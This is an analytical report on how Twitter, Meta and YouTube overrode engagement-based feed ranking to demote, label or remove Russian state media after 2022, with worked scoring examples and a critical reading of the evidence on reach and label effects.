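# Overriding Engagement Ranking in Wartime: Demoting, Labelling and Removing State Media

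## How an engagement-ranked feed works and how operators override it

Most large social media platforms predict how a user will react to each post and put the posts most likely to draw clicks, likes, shares, comments or long viewing near the top of the feed. Drawing these reactions is called the engagement objective. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine on 24 February 2022, Twitter, YouTube and Meta (the owner of Facebook and Instagram) overrode this objective for a small group of sources controlled by the Russian state. They lowered those sources in the feed, stopped recommending them, labelled their posts or blocked them. The companies chose some of these measures themselves and took others because of a European Union ban.

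The two best-known sources are RT and Sputnik. RT is a television network and group of websites that launched in 2005 as Russia Today. Sputnik is a news and radio service of the state company Rossiya Segodnya. Both are state media, meaning news outlets whose editorial line a government controls. The definition excludes publicly funded broadcasters with editorial independence, such as the BBC.

*Look Who's Watching* (Bradshaw, Elswah and Perini, 2023) shows that platforms used different tests for state media. Facebook considered whether an outlet was "wholly or partially under the editorial control of their government". YouTube used government or public funding as its test, and drew heavy criticism for putting the BBC and the American broadcaster PBS in the same category as propaganda outlets. Twitter's old policy exempted state-funded organisations with editorial independence and gave the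 BBC and NPR as examples, according to NPR's *Twitter once muzzled Russian and Chinese state propaganda. That's over now* (2023).

### From candidate posts to a ranked feed

Twitter (now X) published much of its ranking code on 31 March 2023, along with the formula that combines the predictions. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* that no major platform had published such a formula before, and that Twitter's system worked in the standard way most of them do. The code dates from a year after the wartime measures began, so it helps explain how the ranking works but doesn't show what anyone's feed contained in March 2022.

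Each time a user opens the feed, the software gathers about 1,500 candidate posts. Roughly half come from accounts the user follows, as Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, describe the 2023 system, and the rest come from accounts the user does not follow. A simple statistical model thins the pool. A neural network then takes in several thousand features of the user, the author, the post and past engagement. For each remaining post it estimates the probability that this user will reply, repost, like, open the author's profile, watch the video or respond negatively. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

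S = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the predicted probability of reaction k, wₖ is the weight on that reaction, and S is the post's score for one user. In 2023 the weights were 13.5 for a reply, 1.0 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The software then sorts the posts by S, highest first.

The probabilities are forecasts that observation can show to be wrong, whereas the weights, as Li and Gao point out, express the platform's judgement of how much each reaction is worth. Twitter kept the weights in a separate file from the code because its engineers adjusted them often.

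X has since changed the architecture, but it still scores posts with a weighted sum of predicted actions. It published a new version with a different prediction model in January 2026 and cut the weight on replies to 5.0 in August 2026. X (2026) lists fifteen predicted actions in its May 2026 documentation. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post predicted to annoy the user ranks lower. After the posts are sorted, a filter removes deleted posts, spam and gore. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's walk-through of the August code, adds that several adjustments come after the sum. One multiplies scores by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user does not follow.

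None of the fifteen actions concerns who owns or directs the source. The 2023 model does take the author's identity as an input, but only because it helps predict reactions. If the model predicts that a user will react the same way to posts from two outlets, the posts get the same score, even if one outlet has an independent editor and the other takes instructions from a ministry. State control can affect the score only through users' reactions, for instance if people who know about it reply less or press "not interested" more often.

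### Four posts and four overrides

An override is a rule that changes what users see regardless of the engagement prediction, for a reason other than engagement. A small example shows how the main types differ. It uses invented probabilities and Twitter's 2023 weights, and leaves out every other reaction and adjustment. The user follows a friend, a newspaper and a football club, but not the state outlet.

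| Post | Reply | Repost | Like | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State outlet's war video | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.910 |
| Friend's photo | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.825 |
| Newspaper's war report | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.495 |
| Football club's update | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.390 |

The state outlet's video ranks first, although the user is three times as likely to like the friend's photo. Nearly all of the video's score (0.81 of 0.91) comes from the 6% chance of a reply, and the formula counts furious and grateful replies the same.

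Suppose the company multiplies the outlet's scores by 0.5. The video's score drops to 0.455, which puts it in third place, between the newspaper and the football club. This is an example of demotion, which means lowering a source's rank, or barring it from recommendations and search, while leaving its posts on the platform. How far a post falls depends on how its new score compares with the other posts' scores. If the video had started at 2.0, the same multiplier would have left it at 1.0, still in first place.

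Operators can demote an outlet at an earlier step by barring it from recommendations. The video then never enters this user's pool of candidates, and the friend's photo moves up to first place. For someone who follows the outlet, the video keeps its score of 0.91 and its position. Twitter called its version visibility filtering and applied it to search as well. NPR reported that a person who did not follow RT would not find the account by searching for its name.

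A label is a notice on an account or post that identifies the source as controlled or funded by a government. Adding one does not directly change the video's score of 0.91 or the order of the feed. It can affect rank only by changing how users respond. If the label made users less likely to reply, and the model learned to predict a reply probability of 0.04 instead of 0.06, the score would fall to 0.64 and the video would drop to second place. If the label started arguments in the comments, the score would rise.

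Removal makes a source unavailable on the platform, either worldwide or, with a geoblock, only in some countries. Where the removal applies, the video disappears from everyone's feed, including followers' feeds, and users can no longer reach it through search or a direct link. If a geoblock covers France but not Brazil, a user in Brazil still gets the original ranking with the video on top.

In all four cases the weights stay the same. An override that a company adds after deployment without changing the underlying objective is a patch. If the state outlet in the example opens a second account under another name and the model predicts the same reactions to it, the new account's video scores 0.91 and goes to the top until someone adds the account to the list. Changing the weights or the form of the sum would instead affect every source at once.

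X's system still contains patches of this sort, although X says the 2026 version has no hand-engineered features and omits most heuristics. JOPR found a separate visibility system in the August code that can allow a post, cover it with a warning or drop it, with stricter rules for accounts the user does not follow. The code also contains a filter for Brazil's 2026 elections that removes certain posts from recommendations to comply with Brazilian electoral law. This filter treats posts from followed accounts differently.

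### From a lower score to a smaller audience

A post's score affects its reach, the number of people who are shown it, only through a feedback loop between users and the ranking system. Halving the score therefore does not necessarily halve the reach. Twitter multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. Narayanan warned that the resulting change in reach could be smaller than twofold or larger than fourfold, depending on the user and the post.

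A simple model of that loop shows how a cut can grow. Say a post goes first to N people, and each viewer brings in r further viewers on average, through reposts and through the higher predictions that follow from visible engagement. Each of those brings in r more, and so on. When r is below 1 the total audience is

N + Nr + Nr² + … = N / (1 − r)

With N = 1,000 and r = 0.8, the post reaches 5,000 people. If a demotion halves the first audience and changes nothing else, the total also halves, to 2,500. But the multiplier that halves the post's score also applies each time the software ranks the post for somebody new. The post also gets less early engagement, so fewer reposts put it in fewer candidate pools, and a network that uses past engagement as an input receives less of it. If those losses cut r to 0.4, the total is 500 / 0.6, or about 833 people, which is five sixths fewer than without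 the demotion.

The fall in r is an assumption, and r could instead stay close to its original value. An outlet depends less on recommendations if it has loyal followers who seek out its posts and share them. In Twitter's own experiment, the reach of Russian state media fell by 30%, much less than in this example, though Twitter's filter was not a multiplier of 0.5.

### Whether the objective was misaligned

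AI researchers call an objective misaligned when a system that successfully pursues it produces results that the people concerned do not want. Engagement ranking arguably fits this description because a reaction is a poor proxy for approval. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) describes a test of this on X. Researchers surveyed 715 randomly selected users on a standard scale of 19 values, from humility to hedonism, and compared each user's feed of followed accounts with the feed X ranked for them. The ranking was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that agreed with them.

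Li and Gao criticize the use of a sum for the score because a high predicted chance of likes and reposts can make up for a low predicted chance of replies. In their data from the 2024 US election, among posts with the same total engagement, replies made up 33.0% of the engagement with low-credibility sources and 46.4% with high-credibility sources. In their simulations, the sum gave the less credible sources more exposure than a rule that required some replies first.

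Neither of these two works is a study of state media, and they fit together less well than they seem to. Li and Gao treat a reply as a sign of reflection, but according to the Stanford account, platforms weight replies heavily and people often engage because they are angry. Both can be right about some replies, but then no choice of weights on these reactions will recover what users value.

The reasons operators gave for the wartime measures are more direct evidence of a mismatch. When Twitter stopped recommending Russian government accounts in April 2022, it argued that a state which blocks a service at home while using it to speak abroad creates "a severe information imbalance", as quoted in The Moscow Times' *Twitter Moves to Limit Reach of Russian Government Accounts*. Twitter's management said it cared about this imbalance, but the ranking formula has no term for it, so management added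 a rule.

The objection is that calling a feed "misaligned" requires first deciding whose values count. The Stanford researchers measured the feed against each user's own values. By that standard, a person who shares RT's view of the war should probably see more of RT, and demoting it makes that person's feed worse. The EU used another standard. Its Council justified bans on Russian outlets in May 2024 by saying they were under the "permanent direct or indirect control" of Russia's leadership and had been instrumental in supporting the war, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Telegram blocks Russian state-owned media channels in several EU countries*. Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, rejected the premise of both standards, writing in April 2023, "All news is to some degree propaganda. Let people decide for themselves."

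The objection is valid against anyone who calls the objective misaligned without saying whose values it fails to match, but not against the narrower claim that the objective failed to match what a particular party valued at a particular time. In that sense, engagement ranking was misaligned with the aims of Twitter's management in 2022, but much less so with Musk's a year later, when the filters no longer fitted the operator's wishes. Even the narrower claim needs some care, because a company may add an override under government pressure, and the override is then weak evidence of what the company itself values.

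### Chosen and required overrides

Twitter's filters and the steps Meta took worldwide in 2022 were the companies' own policies. Meta stopped showing advertisements from Russian state media, ranked their posts lower and asked users to confirm before they clicked on or shared one, according to heise online's *Meta kicks Russian state media off Facebook, Instagram, Threads and WhatsApp* (2024). YouTube blocked the RT and Sputnik channels in Europe before the EU banned them, and on 11 March 2022 it extended its block on Russian state-funded channels worldwide, although no law required it to.

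The Council adopted the EU ban as a sanction on 1 March 2022, and it took effect the next day. It forbids operators to broadcast the listed outlets' content or help distribute it within the EU. The ban applies only there, so platforms carry it out with geoblocks. A company can withdraw an override it chose, as Twitter later did, but only the Council can lift the sanction.

Some measures fall between a voluntary decision and a legal order. DW reported in 2024 that Meta had blocked users in the EU and the United Kingdom from accessing state media in 2022 after a request. A government's request is not a legal order, but a company may treat it much like one if it expects an order to follow.

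A legal duty also does not guarantee that platforms will block an account. France's media regulator, Arcom, first asked platforms to block accounts under EU sanctions without issuing a formal order. X and Telegram refused, and Meta only cut off the accounts' advertising revenue (Loupia, 2026, *L'Arcom donne 72 heures aux réseaux sociaux pour bloquer des médias russes*).

### Timeline, 2018–2026

- 2 February 2018: YouTube starts labelling state-funded broadcasters for its American audience, the first platform to do so.
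- June 2020: Facebook begins to label outlets under government editorial control.
- August 2020: Twitter announces labels for state-affiliated media from the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. In practice it labelled only Russian and Chinese outlets, Bradshaw and colleagues note. It also stopped recommending the accounts it had labelled.
- February to April 2022: Meta demotes Russian state media worldwide and blocks RT and Sputnik in the EU, as does Twitter. The EU ban takes effect on 2 March, and YouTube's worldwide block follows on 11 March. In April Twitter extends its filters to Russian government accounts.
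- March and April 2023: Twitter drops its filters for Russian, Chinese and Iranian government accounts and state media, and then takes down the labels.
- 16 September 2024: Meta bans RT, Rossiya Segodnya and related organisations from its apps worldwide. The company gave "foreign interference activity" as its reason, in a statement that de Guzman (2024) reported in TIME.
- February 2026: Arcom orders French internet providers to block 35 Russian media sites, as Duchêne (2026) reported in *France orders ISPs to block Russian media sites in propaganda crackdown*.
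- July 2026: The EU's Court of Justice rules, in a case about the publication of RT material in Germany, that the ban covers any openly accessible website, according to RFE/RL's *Суд ЕС*.
- August 2026: The EU's suspensions cover 27 outlets and run until 31 July 2027. A new RT account on X had nevertheless drawn about 6 million views in its first five days in June, according to InternetUA's *Telegram та дзеркальні сайти* (2026).
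- 30 November 2026: Arcom gives Meta, Telegram and X 72 hours to block sanctioned accounts in France.

The November order covers the accounts of 54 official Russian media websites, according to Le Monde's *France orders Meta, Telegram, X to block Russian media accounts* (2026). On X, it covers five RT and Sputnik accounts, according to InternetUA's *У Франції вимагають від соцмереж заблокувати доступ до акаунтів підсанкційних російських медіа* (2026). The order is Arcom's first use of a power that the French parliament created in 2024. If a platform does not comply, the regulator can order internet providers to block the platform itself.

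## Demotion: cutting the reach of Russian state media on Twitter and Facebook

In August 2020, a year and a half before the invasion, Twitter stopped recommending outlets that it labelled as state-affiliated, including Russian ones. The change applied to the home timeline, notifications and search, among other places, according to Twitter's *New labels for government and state-affiliated media accounts*. Twitter notified each account it labelled, and the owner could appeal. The demotion could also apply to individuals, because the company could label an outlet's editor-in-chief and senior staff, according to X's help page on the labels.

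Followers still received the tweets. Yoel Roth, then Twitter's head of site integrity, later wrote that the version of the demotion for government accounts drastically reduced the chance that people would see their tweets "unless they follow them" (quoted in Canal Meio's *Twitter Won't Allow Government Accounts to Tweet PoW Photos*, 2022).

One easy way around the 2020 filter was for an unlabelled account to post a link to an RT article, because the filter covered only tweets from labelled accounts. After the invasion, Twitter counted more than 45,000 such tweets a day from individual users and said that most of the Russian state media content on the platform arrived this way, according to Axios' *Twitter will label all tweets with Russian state media links* (2022). On 28 February 2022, Twitter began automatically labelling these tweets, whoever posted them, and stopped recommending them.

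The other way was through embassies, ministries and officials, whose accounts Twitter had deliberately exempted in 2020. The Conversation's *Russian government accounts are using a Twitter loophole to spread disinformation* describes 75 of these accounts working together to amplify false stories about the war. On 5 April 2022, Twitter extended the filter to Russian government accounts. Fung's *Twitter will no longer amplify or recommend Russian government accounts* reports that there were more than 300 of them. The new rule covered the home timeline, search and the Explore page. It applied to any government that limits access to free information and is fighting another state. Twitter gave the "information imbalance" as its reason. The Statesman reported that the rule applied whether or not the country blocked Twitter itself.

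### Twitter's own results

Twitter released results for both the state media filter and the government filter, but obtained them differently. For state media, according to NPR, it ran a controlled experiment and found that filtering cut the tweets' reach by 30%. In such an experiment, a platform applies the filter to one group of users or tweets but not to a comparable group on the same days. A surge of interest in the war affects both groups, so it can't explain a difference between them.

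Twitter compared figures for government accounts from before and after the change. White (2022), the company's head of public policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, gave what she called early results in a letter to members of the European Parliament and two campaign groups. The accounts' impressions (the number of times their tweets appeared on someone's screen) fell by 49%, engagements per tweet fell by about 25%, and the number of accounts engaging with the tweets fell by 49%.

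This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because anything else that changed in April and May 2022 could also have affected the figures. Public attention to the war may have been fading, for example. White also did not say how often the accounts tweeted, so the published percentages fit at least two explanations. If the accounts tweeted as often as before, each tweet got 49% fewer impressions but only 25% fewer engagements, so engagement per impression rose by almost half (0.75 / 0.51 = 1.47). That is plausible, since the filter removed passers-by from the audience and kept committed followers. If the accounts tweeted about a third less (0.51 / 0.75 = 0.68), each tweet lost only 25% of its impressions, and the rest of the fall came from them posting less.

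The experiment is the stronger evidence, but Twitter published only one number from it. The company did not give the dates, the number of users or tweets, the margin of error, or how it formed the two groups. It is also unclear which tweets the 30% refers to. NPR described them as the tweets of Russian state media, but in Twitter's own statements the figure refers to other people's tweets linking to state media sites. Engadget's *Twitter actioned over 50,000 pieces of misleading Ukraine content* reported it that way in March 2022, and White did so again in May, with the weaker wording that Twitter's measures had been "contributing to" the reduction. If there was only one experiment, and it was about link tweets, the effect on RT's own account is unknown. It could easily be smaller, because a large outlet has many followers whom the filter does not affect.

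White reported more than 260,000 labelled tweets between 28 February and 18 May, or about 3,300 a day. That is less than a tenth of the 45,000 a day that Twitter had counted at the start, and Twitter did not explain the gap. The lower figure is for "unique" tweets, so the higher one may include retweets, and sharing may also have declined. If neither explanation is right, the automatic labels, and with them the demotion, missed most of the tweets they were meant for.

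The EU's code of practice on disinformation asks companies that sign it to report the measured impact of their crisis measures. In its *Code of Practice on Disinformation* report for the second half of 2022, Twitter said it had 100 labels in place for Russian media. It did not fill in the boxes for impact figures on the war in Ukraine, which still contain the form's instructions.

Some outside evidence shows a drop of similar size. NPR cites a 2021 China Media Project report that found engagement with Chinese state media accounts had fallen by at least 20%. Those accounts were under the same filter, and no war complicated the comparison, but this figure also measures engagement rather than reach.

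### An outside test on Twitter

Twitter published no list of the accounts it had labelled, so Aguerri, Santisteban and Miró-Llinares (2024), in *The fight against disinformation and its consequences*, built one by hand. They started from one labelled Russian account, checked which of the accounts it followed also carried the label, and repeated the search from those. After reviewing 36,924 accounts, they had found 90 labelled ones, of which 58 were active: 33 outlets and 25 individual journalists.

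They then compared the 19 days before the invasion with the 19 days after it. The accounts' total retweets rose from 233,508 to 544,467, and the average per tweet rose from 19.5 to 34.1. The war drove this increase, so a plain before-and-after comparison is an unreliable way to measure how Twitter's tougher policy affected the popularity of Russian state media.

To get around the problem, Aguerri and colleagues used an interrupted time series, which compares a measure after an event with the level its earlier trend predicts. They fitted a statistical model to the journalists' daily retweets from 9 January to 28 February 2022, excluding tweets in Russian, and projected it to 15 March. The journalists received an average of 5,306 fewer retweets than the model predicted.

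I would not put much weight on the size of that gap, were it not for the timing.

The journalists' retweets began to weaken on 28 February, when Twitter announced the wider policy. The outlets, which had been under the filter since 2020, kept gaining retweets until 3 or 4 March, when Twitter withheld RT and Sputnik in the EU and Russia blocked Twitter. The outlets therefore serve as a rough comparison group, and fading interest in the war does not easily explain the difference.

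The size of the gap is much less certain. The model's baseline includes the sudden surge in the first days of the invasion, so its projection could easily be too high. Aguerri and colleagues called the reduction apparently slight and said that the model could not prove a causal relationship. The journalists also received the label and the filter together, so the test can't separate the effects of the two.

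### Meta's measures

Within days of the invasion, Meta barred Russian state media from running advertisements or making money on its platforms, as Michigan Public's *Facebook, Google and Twitter limit ads over Russia's invasion of Ukraine* (2022) reported on 26 February. On 1 March Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, announced that the company was demoting Russian state media pages and accounts on Facebook and Instagram worldwide. He called the step "unprecedented", according to Engadget's *Facebook will demote Russian state media across its entire platform*.

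The demotion also covered anyone's Facebook posts that linked to the outlets' websites. Meta had demoted these posts first, over the previous few days, and labelled the links afterwards. It therefore immediately closed the gap that Twitter had left open for eighteen months. But the rule depended on a list of web addresses, and Nimmo and Gleicher acknowledged in *Meta's Adversarial Threat Report, Fourth Quarter 2022* that outlets had begun using new domains to escape it.

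Twitter kept Russian state media's tweets out of recommendations, whereas Meta lowered the rank of their posts. Meta's statement on the policy mentions no exception for people who followed the pages, so a follower of RT on Facebook could stop seeing its posts without unfollowing it. Meta has the view counts but did not publish how far the posts dropped or how many fewer people saw them. Nimmo and Gleicher, who both worked for Meta, wrote only that state media's activity had "reportedly decreased".

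### Fewer posts and less response to each

The main public data come from Graphika, a company that studies online influence operations. It used CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that counted public posts and the reactions to them, to follow about 300 Facebook pages and Instagram accounts that Meta had labelled as Russian state-controlled media. *How to Lose Influence and Alienate People* (Chandra and Ferreira, 2023) found that posting and engagement both rose in the weeks before the invasion and dropped sharply after Meta's restrictions of 26 February to 8 March. *Faltering on Facebook, Ignored on Instagram* (Imas, Ferreira and Chandra, 2024) repeated the analysis a year later, by which time more than half of the pages and accounts had stopped posting.

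| | First study | Second study |
|---|---|---|
| Pages and accounts | 299 | 298 |
| Day measured | 24 August 2022 | 31 January 2024 |
| Day compared with | 24 August 2021 | 31 January 2022 |
| Posts | −43% | −55% |
| Engagement | −80% | −94% |
| Engagement per post (calculated) | −65% | −87% |

The last row follows from the two above it. Total engagement is the number of posts multiplied by the average engagement per post, so dividing what remained of the engagement by what remained of the posts gives the change per post:

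First study: (1 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.20 / 0.57 ≈ 0.35

Second study: (1 − 0.94) / (1 − 0.55) = 0.06 / 0.45 ≈ 0.13

If the outlets had published 100 posts on the earlier day and each had drawn 100 reactions, the total would have been 10,000. In August 2022 they would have published 57 posts and received 2,000 reactions, or about 35 per post. At the earlier rate, those 57 posts would have drawn 5,700. The first study's 80% fall is therefore much larger than reduced posting alone would have produced. With the second study's figures, 45 posts would have drawn 600 reactions, or about 13 each.

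An outlet may post less for reasons other than demotion, such as losing staff or advertising income, or moving its effort to Telegram. A weaker response to each post is closer to what demotion should produce, since fewer people see the post and can react to it.

This calculation does not fully separate the causes, however. Demotion can persuade an outlet that posting is no longer worthwhile, so it may also have caused some of the drop in posts. The average number of reactions per post can also fall simply because popular accounts stop posting. Suppose two pages publish 50 posts each, and one gets 180 reactions per post while the other gets 20. The average is 100. If the popular page goes silent, the average drops to 20, even though the other page still gets as many reactions as before. More than half of the accounts were silent by 2024, so this effect could account for much or very little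 of the 87%, depending on which accounts they were.

### What else happened in the same two weeks

Meta's demotion arrived together with several other events that would have lowered engagement by themselves.

| Date in 2022 | Event | Likely effect on state media pages |
|---|---|---|
| 26 February | Meta's advertising ban is in force | Less paid promotion and less income |
| 27 February | Russia starts to restrict Facebook | Fewer readers in Russia |
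| By 1 March | Meta blocks RT and Sputnik in the EU and Ukraine | No readers there for those outlets |
| 1 March | Meta announces the worldwide demotion | Lower rank everywhere |
| 4 March | Russia officially bans Facebook | Few readers left in Russia |
| 13 March | Russia restricts Instagram | The same on Instagram |

The dates of the Russian restrictions come from *Twitter restricted in Russia amid conflict with Ukraine* (2022) by NetBlocks, which tracks internet access by measuring connections. Some Russians kept their access through VPNs, but many had no VPN. Clegg said on 1 March that Meta could already see its service in Russia deteriorating, according to International Business Times' *Facebook-owner Meta Says It Is Globally Demoting Posts From Russian State Media*.

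How much of the fall could the lost audiences explain? Let s be the share of the earlier engagement per post that came from people who could no longer see the pages, and let d be the fall in engagement among everyone else. Then the part that remains is

(1 − s)(1 − d) = 0.35

in the first study. If nobody lost access, s is zero and the remaining audience reacted 65% less. If 30% of the engagement had come from people who lost access, the fall among the others was 50%. If half had, it was 30%. And if 65% had, there was no fall among the others at all, and the blocks alone could account for the whole drop in engagement per post.

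Graphika's published summaries give no breakdown by country, so s is unknown, but a value around one half is plausible. In Aguerri and colleagues' Twitter sample, 68% of the tweets were in Russian and 43% of the active accounts gave Russia as their location. However, many Russian speakers live outside Russia, and Facebook's audience may have been different.

However, two other research groups, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab and the Alliance for Securing Democracy, found similar drops in engagement among Spanish-language Facebook users, according to CyberScoop's *Russia's information war against Ukraine went stealth after Meta crackdown*. Most Spanish speakers live in the Americas, where neither Russia's ban nor the EU's applied, so their engagement should not have fallen if the blocks alone had caused the drops. Demotion probably did reduce engagement, perhaps with help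 from the advertising ban and the labels.

The advertising ban is harder to rule out as a cause of lost reach on Facebook than on Twitter. Twitter had banned advertisements from RT and Sputnik in 2017 and from all state-backed news media in 2019, so its wartime filter changes did not coincide with a new ban. On Facebook, an outlet lost its paid promotion and its normal ranking within the same few days.

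Graphika's headline figures are also less reliable because each compares only two days, and a single popular video or a slow news day can change the result. The earlier day in the second study, 31 January 2022, fell in the build-up to the invasion, when engagement may already have been above its usual level, which would make the later fall look bigger. The two studies also start from different days, so the difference between 80% and 94% does not measure how much further engagement fell between August 2022 and January 2024.

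By 2024 the outlets were also publishing less about the war and more about the Middle East, along with entertainment and stories promoting Russia. Facebook had said in 2021 that it would rank all political content lower. Graphika's summaries include no comparison with news pages that Meta had not singled out, which would show how much of the fall was common to news pages generally.

Graphika worked with Meta on both studies, and Meta had an obvious interest in showing that its policy worked. That interest is no reason to doubt the counts, but the explanation for the drop deserves scrutiny, and accounts of it differ slightly. Chandra and Ferreira presented the drop as a "compelling illustration" of what platforms can do to limit reach, while CyberScoop reported that the researchers credited both Meta's limits and Russia's own restrictions. The second reading is safer, so neither the 65% nor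 the 87% should be taken as the effect of demotion.

### The fault in Facebook's demotion system

Facebook's demotion system malfunctioned for part of this period. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022) drew on an internal report about what the company's engineers called a "massive ranking failure". A software fault dating from 2019 began to have noticeable effects in October 2021. Instead of demoting posts from accounts that fact-checkers had repeatedly flagged, the system distributed them, and their views rose by as much as 30% worldwide. The engineers could not find the cause, and the surge died down after a few weeks but kept returning until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022.

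The internal investigation found that the system had also failed to properly demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media. Meta had announced its worldwide demotion of Russian state media on 1 March, so the fault overlapped with that policy for ten days.

Meta confirmed the fault but disputed its importance. It said it had detected inconsistencies on five occasions, with small and temporary effects on its internal measures. Arab News' *Internal bug promoted problematic content on Facebook* quoted a spokesman as saying that only "a very small number of views" were affected, because most posts are not eligible for demotion. According to the internal report, up to half of all News Feed views were potentially at risk. Both claims may be true, since a view can be exposed to a risk without containing a harmful post. But the affected views could be a small share of all Facebook views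 and still make up a large share of the views of Russian state media, for which Meta gave no separate figure.

The fault shows a weakness of applying demotion on top of an engagement ranking. When the demotion fails, the demoted posts return to the positions set by their predicted engagement, and the feed still looks normal to users. Removal was more robust in this case, as Meta said the fault did not affect content that met its threshold for deletion.

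The overlap also complicates Graphika's account of a sharp drop after Meta's restrictions. If the demotion of state media was failing badly until 11 March, the blocks in Russia and the EU must have caused more of the early fall. If it was failing only occasionally, the demotion could still have caused much of the fall. CrowdTangle's counts of posts and reactions cannot distinguish these cases, because a demotion that works half the time can produce the same numbers as a milder one that works consistently. Facebook's engineers could see the code and the view counts, and they still needed about five months to find the fault.

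## Labels: telling users that a government controls the source

Unlike a demotion, which works even if users don't know about it, a label has to influence the people who see it. They must notice a label such as "Russia state-affiliated media", understand it and connect it with an opinion of the country it names. Only then might they believe the post less, or be less willing to like and share it.

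Some people drop out at every step, so a label can have a small average effect even if it strongly affects those who take it in. As a rough formula:

average effect = n × u × e

Here n is the share of viewers who notice the label, u is the share of those viewers who understand it, and e is the average change among people who do both. If 30% notice the label, two thirds of them understand it, and those people like the posts 25% less often, total likes fall by only 5%. If people trust the government that the label names, e can have the opposite sign and likes can rise.

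### Noticing the label

YouTube's label was a box below the video that named the Russian government as a full or partial funder of RT and linked to Wikipedia. Nassetta and Gross (2020), in *State media warning labels can counteract the effects of foreign disinformation*, tested it in two experiments, with 580 Americans in April 2020 and 1,275 in July. They recruited participants through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned each person one of four videos: a video about birdwatching, an RT clip without a label, the same clip with YouTube's real label, or the same clip with the label's text inside the video for ten extra seconds at the start and end.

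Between the two experiments YouTube changed the box from light grey to a more visible blue.

| Version | Noticed a label | Knew RT was state-funded |
|---|---|---|
| April, grey box below the video | 38% | 36% |
| April, text inside the video | 75% | 48% |
| July, no label | – | 41% |
| July, blue box below the video | 51% | 51% |
| July, text inside the video | 71% | 64% |

(The 48% and 41% follow from the percentage-point differences that Nassetta and Gross report.)

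The change from a grey box to a blue one probably explains less of the rise in knowledge of RT's funding, from 36% in April to 51% in July, than the researchers claim. In April, people who saw the grey box knew no more than those who saw no label, so about 36% of the unlabelled group must have known too. By July, 41% of the unlabelled group knew. The blue box therefore added about 10 points, and the other 5 probably reflect a different video or a different set of participants.

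Twitter's tag, small grey text under the account's name, was harder to spot. Betzer, Booth and colleagues (2025), in *State media tagging does not affect perceived tweet accuracy*, tested the real design in May 2022 on 2,555 Americans, also recruited through Mechanical Turk. Each participant rated the accuracy of 16 tweets, including three true and three false ones that appeared under the name of the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Depending on the group, those six carried the tag "China state-affiliated media", "Serbia state-affiliated media" or just "State-affiliated media". A fourth group saw fact-check labels on the false tweets, and a fifth saw no tags.

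Afterwards, Betzer and colleagues asked people which tags they had seen. Only 31.3% of the Serbia group, and 25.2% of the group with no country named, correctly reported a state media tag and nothing else. The figure for the China group was 14.6%, but one of that group's tweets mistakenly carried a fact-check label and another lacked the state media tag. In the fact-check group, 52.1% remembered the fact-checks, which were larger, blue and placed directly below the tweet.

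Even these figures are probably too high, because 11.0% of the people who had seen no tags also reported a state media tag. If the same share of people guessed in every group, about 23% of the Serbia group and 16% of the group with no country named actually noticed the tag. Inattention does not explain these low rates, because 84.2% of participants could look at a list of tweets and pick out one they had seen.

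Users are more likely to notice warnings that interrupt them. *Adapting Security Warnings to Counter Online Disinformation* (2021) tested this in a laboratory with a simulated search task. Users routinely ignored warnings placed alongside the content, but they noticed interstitial warnings, which appear before a page loads, and responded by looking for other sources. Meta's 2022 prompt asking users to confirm before clicking on or sharing Russian state media is closer to an interstitial than to a label.

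### Understanding what it means

A label can't inform people who already know who runs the outlet. In Nassetta and Gross's July experiment, 59% of participants did not know about RT's funding. About one in six of them learned of it from YouTube's blue box (10 of the 59 percentage points), and about two in five learned of it from the text inside the video (23 of the 59).

People who noticed a label did not always learn from it. In April, three quarters of the people who saw the text inside the video said they had noticed a label, but fewer than half could say that RT was state-funded. Nassetta and Gross conclude that people must also absorb the information and believe it.

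Users who notice a label may not see it as a reason for doubt. Before showing any tweets, Betzer and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted state-affiliated media to report the news accurately. A third (33.2%) said a moderate amount or a great deal. Among these people, the China and Serbia tags made false tweets seem slightly more accurate, by about 0.12 points on a four-point scale. The researchers planned this analysis only after collecting the data, so the result needs to be replicated, but some people may have read the tag as a sign of official standing.

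YouTube's label mentions funding, and the company applied the same test to the BBC. Twitter meant its tag for outlets under state control, but in China that category includes very different kinds of journalism. Twitter tagged both the People's Daily, the Communist Party's main newspaper, and Caixin, a business outlet that questioned the official COVID-19 death toll in Wuhan in March 2020. Fang Kecheng, a journalism scholar at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, told the China Media Project that the tag lacked important context and suggested linking it to a website with details about each outlet.

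### The country on the label

Both companies' labels give users a fact about a post's source without marking the post as false. How users interpret that fact depends partly on the country.

*Countering State-Controlled Media Propaganda Through Labeling* (Moravec, Collis and Wolczynski, 2023) reports two randomised online experiments on people's intention to engage with Facebook posts. The "state-controlled media" label reduced engagement if people noticed it and had a negative view of the country named. Training made people more likely to notice the label. The label may increase engagement for countries that people view positively, such as Canada.

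Betzer and colleagues tried to isolate the country's effect by changing only which country the tag named. They chose the Global Times because its name does not mention China and few Americans know it. Only 12.6% of participants said they had heard of it, about the same as the 12.3% who claimed to know "The Centennial", which the researchers had invented. More participants viewed Serbia favourably (40.7%) than China (19.1%), but average accuracy ratings of false tweets differed by only 0.010 points between the groups shown the two tags.

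This doesn't contradict the Facebook result, because most of these participants overlooked the tag and so could not react to the country on it. If a fifth of them noticed it, and the country made a difference of 0.2 points among those people, the overall difference would be 0.04. That is too small for the experiment to distinguish reliably from zero, since its 95% confidence interval (the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data) runs from −0.079 to 0.059.

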